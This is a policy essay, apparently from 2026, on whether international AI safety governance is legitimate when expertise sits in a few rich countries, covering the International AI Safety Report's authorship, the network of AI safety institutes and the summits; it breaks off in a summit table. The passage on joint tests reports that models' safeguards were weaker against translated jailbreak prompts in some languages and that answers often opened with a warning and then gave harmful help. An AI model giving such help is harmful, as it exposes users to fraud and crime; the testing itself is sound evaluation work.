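# The legitimacy of international AI safety governance when expertise sits in a few rich countries

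## What is being governed, and what would make its governance legitimate?

International AI safety governance consists of the reports, institutes, meetings and rules through which governments, scientists and companies try to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It deals mainly with general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of tasks, such as large language models and the agents that developers build on them. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time. Companies in the United States and China train almost all frontier models, but the models affect people in every country.

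The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) shows how concentrated AI development is. In 2025, institutions based in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, institutions in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models. The United States hosted 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15%, and the rest of the world 10%. The supply chain is even more concentrated, because one company has 80% or more of the world market at several steps: ASML in Europe for lithography machines, TSMC in East Asia for leading-edge chip production, and NVIDIA in the United States for chip design.

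The panel took these counts from other people's datasets, and they are imprecise. The 500 clusters don't include any that their owners keep secret, and deciding which models are "notable" takes judgment. But only a very large error would change the overall pattern, because roughly 190 countries together made about one notable model in eight.

The risks are spread much more widely than the laboratories. Some are model risks, which come from what a model can do, such as deceive its users or assist a cyberattack against a hospital on another continent. Others are deployment risks, which depend on how people use a system in a given place. The United Nations panel found that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. It gave the example of a mobile money scam in a local language in East Africa, which safeguards may not be suited to.

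Most governments can do little about either. The panel says they depend on systems they cannot "build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". Many rich countries also lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel also cited a count by the UN's trade and development body, which found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. That count predates the UN's own forum, which first met in July 2026. Citizens of countries such as Kenya and Peru have no say in who governs the United States or China.

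Five institutions do most of the international work on AI safety. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the science of what general-purpose AI can do and what could go wrong. Its full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, connects government bodies that study and test advanced models. A series of summits has brought governments and companies together, at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) lists the commissioning of the Safety Report among the summits' early achievements. The Independent International Scientific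 Panel on AI (the UN Panel) is the source of the figures above. The UN General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, and they serve in their personal capacity (United Nations, 2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's forum for governments, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

### The right to rule, and the belief in it

A critic who calls one of these bodies illegitimate may mean that it has no right to its role, or that too few people accept it. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish these meanings in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, which means issuing rules and attaching penalties to breaking them or benefits to following them. It has perceived legitimacy (they say "sociological") if people widely believe that it has that right. Surveys can measure this belief but can't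 establish the right itself, since people may distrust a well-run body or trust a badly run one for years.

Perceived legitimacy still matters in practice, because international institutions mostly work by coordination, which fails if the states concerned do not treat the rules as binding or if others obstruct them.

On the lawyer's view, an institution gets its right to govern from the consent of states. Buchanan and Keohane reject this view, arguing that many governments are themselves illegitimate and so have no legitimacy to pass on. Consent is also hardly voluntary for a small, weak democracy that would lose a great deal by staying out of the World Trade Organization. One could say much the same of a country that has to choose between foreign AI models on the makers' terms and no frontier models at all. Buchanan and Keohane do treat the continuing consent of democracies as a presumptive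 requirement, but they consider it insufficient because democracies tend to be rich, and an institution that answers only to them may work against the world's poorest people. They also do not think a global democracy could supply the missing authority, because no worldwide political community exists to run one.

Their standard starts with three criteria. An institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights. It must deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would deliver much better. And its conduct must match its professed procedures and goals. The more fully it meets these criteria, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. But they concede that a ban on violating basic rights does not address the complaint that rich countries dominate such bodies unfairly, so they also require openness. Outsiders must be able to get the information they need to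 challenge how the institution works, including whom it answers to, and the institution must be able to change in response. Accountability alone is not enough, because it matters to whom an institution is accountable. The World Bank, in their example, has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors.

On this view, a safety body can be legitimate even if most of its experts come from a few rich countries, but it would lose much of its legitimacy if outsiders had no way to contest which harms it studies and for whom. Someone who considers equal representation itself a basic demand of justice will find this standard too lenient. Buchanan and Keohane reply that progress on justice requires working institutions, but that is unlikely to satisfy a government that has waited a long time for its seat.

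### Who takes part, how the work is done, and what comes of it

Political scientists who study the European Union use a finer set of terms that also suits expert bodies. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) traces two of them through Fritz Scharpf's 1999 work to Abraham Lincoln's formula of government by, of and for the people. Input legitimacy depends on who participates and whom they represent. Output legitimacy depends on whether decisions solve the problems of the people they affect. Schmidt adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between the two is efficient and open to view, whether decision-makers can be held to account, and whether outsiders get a hearing.

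The input legitimacy of a scientific assessment of AI depends on who writes the assessment and who picks the writers. Its throughput legitimacy depends on things like whether reviewers from small countries get the drafts in time and whether anyone has to answer their comments. Its output legitimacy depends on whether a regulator can use the finished text.

According to Schmidt, Scharpf thought the EU had to justify itself mainly by its output, because Europeans lacked the shared identity that makes voting together meaningful. The world has even less of a shared identity, so one would expect defenders of small expert bodies to argue from results, and some do. Velasco and colleagues propose that future summits keep a core track on advanced AI for a limited group of participants and open a second track to more countries. The criteria for joining the core track could include a country's AI capabilities,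 its regulation or its pool of expert talent.

Output is a difficult basis for legitimacy because it is hard to observe. A safety body succeeds when a catastrophe doesn't happen, but there are many other reasons one might not happen. The UN Panel describes a related dilemma, in which governments need evidence to act but may have it only when acting is too late. If results cannot show in time whether an institution works, its legitimacy depends more on who took part and how they worked. Schmidt hopes that reformers could make improvements in input, throughput and output reinforce one another, but it is easy to think of additions to a panel that would slow its work without making it any fairer.

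### When a sound report still fails

Scientific assessments also have to be useful to the people who read them. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues studied how research on water, farming, fisheries and the El Niño climate cycle reached decision-makers, or failed to. They concluded that users must see information as credible, salient and legitimate. Credible information is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Salient information bears on choices the user faces and arrives in time to help. Information is legitimate when the user sees the process behind it as unbiased, fair and attentive to different people's values and concerns, which is a narrower sense of legitimacy than a right to rule. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), their follow-up article, argues that efforts to put science to use are more likely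 to succeed when they improve all three qualities together.

The early Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, shows that people can accept a report's science and still object to who was left out of producing it. Its founders gave priority to credibility, with peer review and careful vetting of participants. But only a few developing countries attended when work began in November 1988, and participants from those countries soon asked where their scientists and perspectives were. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the IPCC's first chairman, had anticipated this problem. Skodvin recounts in *Origin and Design* that Bolin told a sceptical colleague in the mid-1980s that many countries "simply don't trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers have not participated".

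In 1989 the IPCC set up a special committee on low participation. In its 1990 summary, which the IPCC (2018) later put online, the committee attributed the problem to a lack of information, poor communication, too few trained people, weak coordination between ministries, and lack of money. It recommended steady travel funding and support for more than one expert per country. It also insisted that full participation meant building the competence to judge the science at home, which travel funding does not provide.

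A report can fail on salience too. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the parties to the UN biodiversity treaty largely ignored because it addressed questions that those governments had little interest in. An AI assessment that dwelt on loss of control and said little about fraud in local languages might likewise be ignored by a ministry whose daily problem is fraud, however good its science. Improving a report in one respect can also weaken it in another. Involving politicians may make a report more relevant and seem fairer, but also lead scientists to suspect that the politicians wrote the conclusions.

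### Which countries are the Global South, and which are middle powers

"Global South" means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Some authors prefer "Global Majority". No treaty lists these countries. The nearest thing to a list at the UN is the membership of the Group of 77, a negotiating bloc that has grown to 134 developing countries. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, used to represent the group in talks on AI.

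Several countries fit badly into the Global South. China calls itself a developing country and aligns with the Group of 77, which issues statements as "the Group of 77 and China", yet it is second only to the United States in AI. Singapore is a member of the group and is richer per person than most of Europe. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar are also members, and they can buy computing power on a scale that few African governments could consider. The Global South has at least 15% of the computing power in the UN Panel's count if China is included, but less than 10% if it is not, because the tenth held outside the United States and China also includes Europe, Japan and Canada.

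A middle power is a state with diplomatic or economic weight but no decisive control over frontier AI, such as Canada, India, Brazil or South Korea. The label overlaps with "Global South", since India and Brazil fit both. Canada and South Korea are rich but still depend heavily on foreign models. Singapore and the larger Gulf states arguably fit better as middle powers than as part of the Global South.

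### Informing and binding

None of the five institutions rules in Buchanan and Keohane's sense. The Safety Report and the UN Panel offer findings, and the Panel describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The Network works on testing methods, the summits have produced declarations and voluntary commitments, and the Global Dialogue is a forum for discussion. A government can ignore all of them without breaking any law. Binding rules come from states and from the European Union, whose law will require providers of high-risk AI systems on its market, including foreign providers, to report serious incidents.

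A body that only informs needs less consent than one that makes binding rules. People are expected to obey a rule even if they think it is mistaken, so Buchanan and Keohane say that a legitimate ruler must give people a reason to comply that does not depend on the merits of each rule. A finding is only presented as true, and anyone may reject it by producing better evidence. Buchanan and Keohane do not discuss purely advisory bodies, but their definition seems to imply that such a body needs a weaker mandate than a regulator.

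It is less clear how much thinner, because advice can become rules. At Seoul, governments got leading companies to promise risk management frameworks in time for the Paris summit. According to Velasco and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI then built on the summit commitments. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with EU law. Governments that were not at Seoul were therefore absent when the terms were still open.

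States also differ in whether they can check a finding themselves. Cash and colleagues observe that people who cannot evaluate a claim judge it "by proxy", from who took part and which organisations stand behind it. A state with its own testing laboratory can treat a finding about a model's ability to assist cyberattacks as evidence and try to reproduce it, while a state without one has to accept or reject it largely based on who is speaking, which is close to accepting a ruling. Most states are in the latter position with frontier AI, so they have more reason to want their own experts among the authors than these bodies' modest formal powers would suggest.

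## Who writes the International AI Safety Report?

Governments asked for the Safety Report but cannot edit it. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 30 countries agreed to support an independent international report on what frontier AI can do and how it could cause harm. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to deliver it and gave him a secretariat. In its notice *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the UK government promised to keep providing the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". A year later, the secretariat had not moved. Of the 14 staff named in the 2026 edition, nine work at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, and five at Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded.

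### From first draft to final wording

The working rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, who joins the writing group and the final wording. These rules formally covered only the first report, but the 2026 edition divides the powers the same way. The chair has ultimate responsibility, and the writing team under him has "full discretion" over the content.

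Mila finds the writers, and the chair appoints them. In May 2025 the UK government (2025) published a notice that it had awarded Mila the contract to find and recruit experts for the 2025/2026 report. When Mila advertised for writers for the first report, applicants had to be close to finishing a PhD, or have equivalent experience, and write clearly for policymakers. They also needed expertise in AI misuse, systemic risks, the testing of frontier capabilities, or risk management. The job took one or two weeks of full-time work. Not all the writers are senior. Tiancheng Hu, a PhD student at the University of Cambridge, co-wrote the 2026 section on current capabilities, according to the university.

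The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how its drafts are reviewed. Outside specialists read early versions. The team then consolidates the draft and sends it to the Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior advisers drawn from leading researchers, and to companies and civil society organisations. The writers and the chair adopt the comments they think appropriate.

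Only the chair and the writing team can change the text. Governments and international organisations nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which gives "technical feedback only". The 2024 rules ask the chair and the secretariat to seek consensus among the panel's members. If they fail, the chair decides, and members who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules don't require the writers to answer comments. The UK government cited the IPCC as an inspiration for the report's principles, but governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, while no government approves any of the Safety Report's text. The think tank IISD credits the Expert Advisory Panel with shaping the report's scope, but under the 2024 rules the panel could only advise on scope, and the chair decided it.

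The secretariat has no vote either, though it works much more closely with the text than any government's nominee. Under the rules, it collates the Expert Advisory Panel's comments, coordinates the edits that follow, and advises the chair on whom to recruit and how to make the report suitable for policymakers. The UK government stated that neither industry nor government had any influence over the content of the 2025 edition. The chair's final say helps protect against such influence, but outsiders mostly have to take the statement on trust, and the government that made it holds the copyright, employs most of the secretariat and awarded the contract.

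### Counting the contributors

Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers below the chair: two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. The table below groups writers and senior advisers by the country of their listed workplace, and members of the Expert Advisory Panel by the country that nominated them. "North America" means the United States and Canada, and both Mexico and Türkiye count as outside. The count omits the chair, two people who advised him during planning, and the nominees of the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). The figures for the earlier edition come from the contributors' list in Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

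| Group | 2025 edition | Of whom outside Europe and North America | 2026 edition | Of whom outside Europe and North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 30 | 2 | 33 | 1 |
| Senior advisers | 32 | 5 | 24 | 4 |
| Country nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel | 30 | 19 | 29 | 19 |

About a third of the 2026 edition's 33 writers work at American organisations and another third at British ones. Only one, Kwan Yee Ng of the AI safety group Concordia AI in Beijing, works at an organisation outside Europe and North America. Ng also wrote for the 2025 edition, alongside Leila Khalatbari of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Neither edition had a writer at an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The 2026 edition lists Stephen Clare and Girish Sastry as "independent", but even if both lived outside Europe and North America, the total would be three of 33.

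The four senior advisers are Teresa Ludermir at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, Alvaro Soto at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The 2025 figure of five could be as high as seven, because the list gives only the jobs that two advisers, Olubayo Adekanmbi and Pascale Fung, took up afterwards.

A count by nationality would look more varied, because universities in Europe and North America recruit worldwide, but the contributors' page does not give nationalities. The table counts Jane Munga, a Kenyan specialist in technology policy, as North American because she works for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. It counts Vidushi Marda, an Indian lawyer, the same way because of her employer, the AI Collaborative. Which count matters more depends on the complaint. A researcher who grew up in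 Lagos and works in Boston may well know how fraudsters operate in Nigeria, but their experience of writing the report does not build the competence in their home country that the IPCC's committee called for.

The Expert Advisory Panel is much more international. Of its 29 countries, 11 belong to the Global South according to the Group of 77's membership list, or 12 with China. Three are African: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Its membership still follows the list of countries Britain invited to the Bletchley summit. The 2024 rules called for membership to be reviewed after each summit, but no country joined between the two editions, and more than 160 UN member states have no nominee of their own. Not all the nominees are scientists. The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* includes professors from Brazil, Chile and India, but roughly half of the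 country nominees held government posts. Türkiye's nominee was the director general for EU and foreign relations at its industry ministry.

That list also showed Australia and the Philippines, which both had members for the 2025 edition, as "awaiting nomination" in the month when planning for the new edition ended. Both countries had members by publication. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* page names Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency CSIRO, as Australia's member. A government that nominates this late can still comment on drafts, but it has missed much of the discussion of what the report should cover.

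The United States had a nominee in July 2025, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, but it is not among the 29 countries in the February 2026 edition. The total was still 30 in the two shorter Key Updates published between the full editions, in October and November 2025. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version, for reasons that remain unclear. Its departure removed one commenter, but about a third of the writers are still at American organisations.

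Descriptions of the report tend not to distinguish its writers from its advisory panel. The University of Cambridge says the report has contributors from more than 30 countries, but the writers work in about seven. In the report's catalogue entry, Bengio and colleagues list 92 authors, including the 32 members of the Expert Advisory Panel. A reader who saw only the author list could easily conclude that people from Kenya, Indonesia and Chile wrote the report with people from Stanford and Oxford.

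The list of outside reviewers has widened the most, from 19 civil society organisations and 14 companies in 2025 to 30 and 18 in 2026. The newcomers include the African Centre for Technology Studies, the Equiano Institute, which works on AI in Africa, two Indian organisations (Digital Futures Lab and the industry association NASSCOM), and the companies Digital Umuganda in Rwanda and Qhala in Kenya. The Chinese developer Zhipu, a reviewer in 2025, is no longer on the list. Five of the 30 civil society reviewers, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also employ one of the writers, so counting all 30 overstates how much the review broadens participation.

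### What the 2026 edition left out

The 2025 edition had 13 sections on particular risks, and the 2026 edition has eight. Bengio and colleagues say they limited the new edition to "emerging risks", which they define as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They acknowledge in a footnote that this scope is narrower than that of the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

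The 2026 edition also drops two sections that the footnote does not mention, one on the global divide in AI research and development and one on market concentration, where many users depend on a few companies. Developing countries have similar complaints. The edition still reports that adoption is uneven, with use probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It adds one new risk section, on human autonomy.

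Bengio argues in the foreword that careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other efforts, above all the UN Panel. He adds that the change followed "extensive consultation", though the foreword does not name the people consulted. Elsewhere, the report cites the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit and which emphasised particular safety risks at the frontier.

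The declaration would have supported the wider scope equally well, since it also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, as Bengio and colleagues note. Dividing the work with the UN is a better reason for the narrower scope. Even a report of over 200 pages cannot cover everything, and a second body with a broader membership seems a sensible place for questions about fairness. But the UN Panel got its members only in the month the narrower edition came out, so the Safety Report had dropped these subjects before the Panel could start on them.

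Besides distant catastrophes, the report still covers scams, blackmail, non-consensual intimate imagery and effects on jobs, which people in poor countries also face. In the first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) also warned that most evaluations use only English and may therefore overestimate what models can do in other languages, a problem that bears directly on those countries.

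Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister responsible for information technology, wrote a foreword because India was hosting the next summit. He supports the work on model evaluations and safety commitments. But he writes that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and he calls responsible openness of AI models and fair access to computing power and data essential. The 2026 edition covers openness in a section on models that anyone can download. His other concerns are largely about who gets to build and use AI, and this edition gives them less room than its predecessor did. Vaishnaw also says the report reviews concentration of power, but no section has that name. Bengio told Transformer, a news site about AI policy, that the use of AI to entrench monopolies or political power gets less attention than it deserves.

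### The case for a small team of experts

Defenders of this arrangement can say that a scientific report needs authors who know the science. Most people who test frontier models, study how attackers get past safeguards or forecast capabilities work in a few countries, so a team chosen for expertise will come mostly from those countries. Other countries have a say through the Expert Advisory Panel, to which over 30 governments and international organisations have named reviewers.

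Denying governments control over the report's wording also has advantages for small countries. The United States could withdraw its support from the 2026 edition, but it could not remove a paragraph or delay publication. If governments had to approve the wording, the two that matter most to frontier AI would probably gain more from it than Rwanda would. But the same rule means that if Rwanda's nominee finds a serious omission, the nominee can get it corrected only by persuading the writers.

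The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued for a separate assessment of the risks from advanced AI, led by independent scientists, because it could work faster and with more technical depth than a UN process. Bengio and his colleagues have since shown that they can work fast, producing the two Key Updates within two months of each other because the field was moving too quickly for one publication a year.

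But the faster publications drew on an even narrower group. Counting lead writers, the October update had 18 writers and the November update, Bengio and colleagues' survey of technical safeguards, had 13. By the rule used in the table, none of them worked at an organisation outside Europe and North America. Tight deadlines favour people the organisers already know and can reach immediately. The Carnegie Endowment had made its proposal conditional on greater global inclusion than in the British-led report, data from a wider range of sources, and a permanent institutional home. The 2026 edition has more reviewers from Africa and India, but it has one fewer writer from outside Europe and North America and no permanent home.

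The argument from expertise explains why most of the writers come from rich countries, but it hardly explains why none come from India or Latin America, since the project already relies on researchers there to advise or comment on the drafts. Some of them may prefer an adviser's workload to a writer's. The choice of topics also partly determines who counts as an expert. Most specialists in biological misuse and loss of control are near the frontier laboratories, but a team that also needed people who study exclusion from credit or failures in local languages would have reason to look elsewhere. Broadening the team would not require giving governments control of the text, because the chair already appoints the writers. Under the present rules, he could ask Ludermir in Recife, or India's nominee Balaraman Ravindran in Chennai, to write a section of the next edition.

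## Who belongs to the network of AI safety institutes?

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through its AI safety institute or a public office that does similar work. The Network is much smaller than the Safety Report's advisory panel. Kenya and Singapore are the only members from the Global South, going by the Group of 77's list. No member is from Latin America or South Asia.

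### How countries got their seats

The plan for a network came out of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The signatories wanted a network "among key partners" but did not say who those partners were or how a country could become one.

Kenya got a seat in the Network without signing the statement, while two signatories, Germany and Italy, were left out. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that both European countries were potential members until September 2024, when the US secretaries of commerce and state confirmed Kenya as the final member instead. CSIS gives no reason for the change. Europe lost fairly little, because France has its own seat and the EU's AI Office represents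 the whole bloc. Without Kenya, the Network would have started with Singapore as its only developing country.

The institutes launched the Network in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. NIST (2024), the American standards agency, called the ten "initial members", which suggests that it expected more to join, but the membership was still the same in July 2026. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) promises to engage countries "at all levels of development" and to share information and tools with them. Neither it nor the announcements of December 2025 and July 2026 contain a rule on how any of those countries could join.

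CSIS had suggested a rule before the launch. Prospective members would have to show a minimum of expertise and capacity, and other interested countries could work with the Network through bodies such as the OECD or the G20. This would keep meetings small and technical, but it is not clear that all the existing members would have passed. CSIS itself noted that Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would even set up an institute. It also proposed that members who contributed more money and expertise should get more say, which it expected to put the United States and Britain in the lead. (Microsoft funded the paper.)

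India, Brazil and China are not on the membership list that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave in July 2026, though all three have nominees on the Safety Report's advisory panel. They may still have had some contact with the Network. Scientists from non-member governments attended the San Francisco launch, although NIST did not name the governments, and the Network planned to meet at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The official lists include only members, so they don't show whether any of the three has attended as an observer.

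China seems unlikely to join while the United States is a member. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering "authoritarian influence" as one of the agency's aims in the Network. It is less clear why India and Brazil are not members, and because there is no published membership rule, neither government can point to a requirement it has met.

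Every official list since the Network's launch names ten members. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts eleven, an error that may come from the Seoul Statement, which had eleven signatories. The paper also describes the Safety Report as the Network's first report, but the Safety Report is older than the Network, and the Seoul Statement already mentioned it by name.

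### What a seat gives, and what it doesn't

Members write common methods for testing AI. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points on which they agree. For instance, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and consider how a model behaves in different languages and cultures. Anyone can read the list, so the advantage of membership is helping to write it. That could matter later if regulators or companies adopt the methods as standards.

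Members also have regular contact with the institutes that test models before release, but membership doesn't give them access to the models. Each institute has to arrange that itself, mostly through voluntary agreements with companies. The EU is in a different position because its AI Office is also a regulator, the only one in the Network. In 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US institute, told CSIS that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with her institute on testing. CSIS warned that institutes may face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models, and the Mission Statement provides for sharing the results of members' own evaluations only "as appropriate". A Kenyan official can attend a workshop with people who have tested an unreleased model and still have no right to test it or see the full results.

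The institutes also differ in money and staff, though the available figures are from autumn 2024 and some come from CSIS's private conversations with officials. Most of the established institutes had around $10 million a year and 20 to 30 staff. Britain's had about £50 million ($65 million) a year. The US government had asked Congress for an extra $47.7 million for its institute and related work on AI standards, and Canada had pledged C$50 million (about US$36 million) over an unspecified period. CSIS expected the AI safety unit in the EU's AI Office to have about 50 staff. Kenya has since set up an institute with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no public record that it has its own computing power.

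### The joint tests

The Network has published three joint testing exercises, and Adan and colleagues found no later one by October 2026. They used the reports to record what each member did, and the table gives their totals. A member counts as leading an exercise if it led any part.

| Member | Signed the Seoul Statement | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | 3 | 3 |
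| United Kingdom | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| United States | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| France | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| European Union | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | No | 0 | 0 |

Canada's place next to Kenya suggests that national wealth doesn't fully explain who runs the tests. As Adan and colleagues point out, the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members', and Canada or Kenya may have preferred other tasks. Still, a small group of institutes has run most of the tests, and Singapore, a city-state with no frontier developer, has done at least as much as any other member.

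In the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general academic knowledge, tendency to make things up and performance across languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The institutes also found that small differences in method could change the results, which gave them a practical reason to agree on methods.

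Singapore led the second exercise in February 2025, with Japan as co-lead, while Britain ran a separate strand on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the multilingual part worked. The institutes took 699 English prompts from existing test sets and translated them, in full or in part, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its instructions). Singapore then put the prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language checked its grades.

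Human graders found the two models' answers acceptable 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages, though every language scored within roughly 10 to 15% of English. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

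The automated grader disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Most often, an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the grader accepted it because of the warning. Kenya's reviewers caught a different mistake, in which the grader recorded that the model had not refused, although its Kiswahili answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

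These numbers are only indicative because most results come from a single run on two models, and most languages had few reviewers. Some prompts also didn't suit every country. Canada translated its Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Another prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but that copyright had already expired in Canada. What counts as harm can therefore depend on who judges the answers, and the Network had no member from Hong Kong or mainland China to judge the Cantonese ones.

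The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. The United States did not take part. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which the lead institute then ran. Automated graders did worse than before. Their judgments differed from people's in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which model did the grading. Adan and colleagues note that in most risk categories the difference was greatest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, had no institute in the exercise.

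The tests have had some use outside the Network. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, cites the multilingual exercise in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) as evidence that safety training can be less effective in languages other than English. The citation shows that developers' representatives have read the results, but not that any company has changed a model because of them. Singapore and South Korea also followed up the third exercise by testing how agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding, and published the results as *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

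Anyone can download Mistral Large, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, so the institutes could test them without a company's permission. This made the work easy to share, but it also means the exercises provide little evidence of whether members would share access to an unreleased model.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that safety institutes concentrate on frontier models and do not check systems already in use, such as an algorithm that scores families for child-welfare services. This criticism holds despite their mistakes about the network's membership. The joint tests did use released models, and fraud in Kiswahili is as much a deployment risk as a model risk, but none of the three exercises tested a system that a ministry or a bank was using on real people.

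### The Network without "safety"

When the members met in San Diego in December 2025, they removed "safety" from the Network's name. Two leading members had already dropped the word from the names of their own institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute, and the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the Network's change of name to its long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also announced that Britain would become the Network Coordinator and help shape the common work. The release covers measurement, trust and adoption but does not mention inclusion, one of the four priorities members set at the launch.

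The new name describes the Network's work fairly well, since most of its output is about how to test models. It may also have helped keep the United States involved. The Americans missed the third exercise, but CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST now says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation and "reflect American values", and that it will keep advocating for US interests. The American institute had also agreed to the 2024 Mission Statement, which referred to AI that "benefits all of humanity".

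The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first guidance on best practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and bringing out a model's full capabilities. It builds mainly on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. NIST, which has an interest in taking credit, had already claimed in February that the emerging consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. The guidance does suggest that a member with a developed draft can set the starting point for the rest.

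Smaller institutes contributed too. Singapore's wrote about how to test whole AI systems, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to do first when time, computing power and expertise are short. France's contribution is probably the most useful of the three for a government that is only starting to build an institute. The members plan to work on guidance for testing agents next.

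## How did the summits' agenda change, and who changed it?

Governments have held four summits on AI since 2023, and the focus of their declarations has moved from the dangers of frontier models to access, development and growth. Severe risk had its own paragraph in the Bletchley Park declaration but is missing from the New Delhi one. The number of countries that signed rose from 28 to 90 over the same period.

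| Summit | Title | Countries that signed | Of which in the Group of 77 | Frontier risk in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 | 11 | Possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
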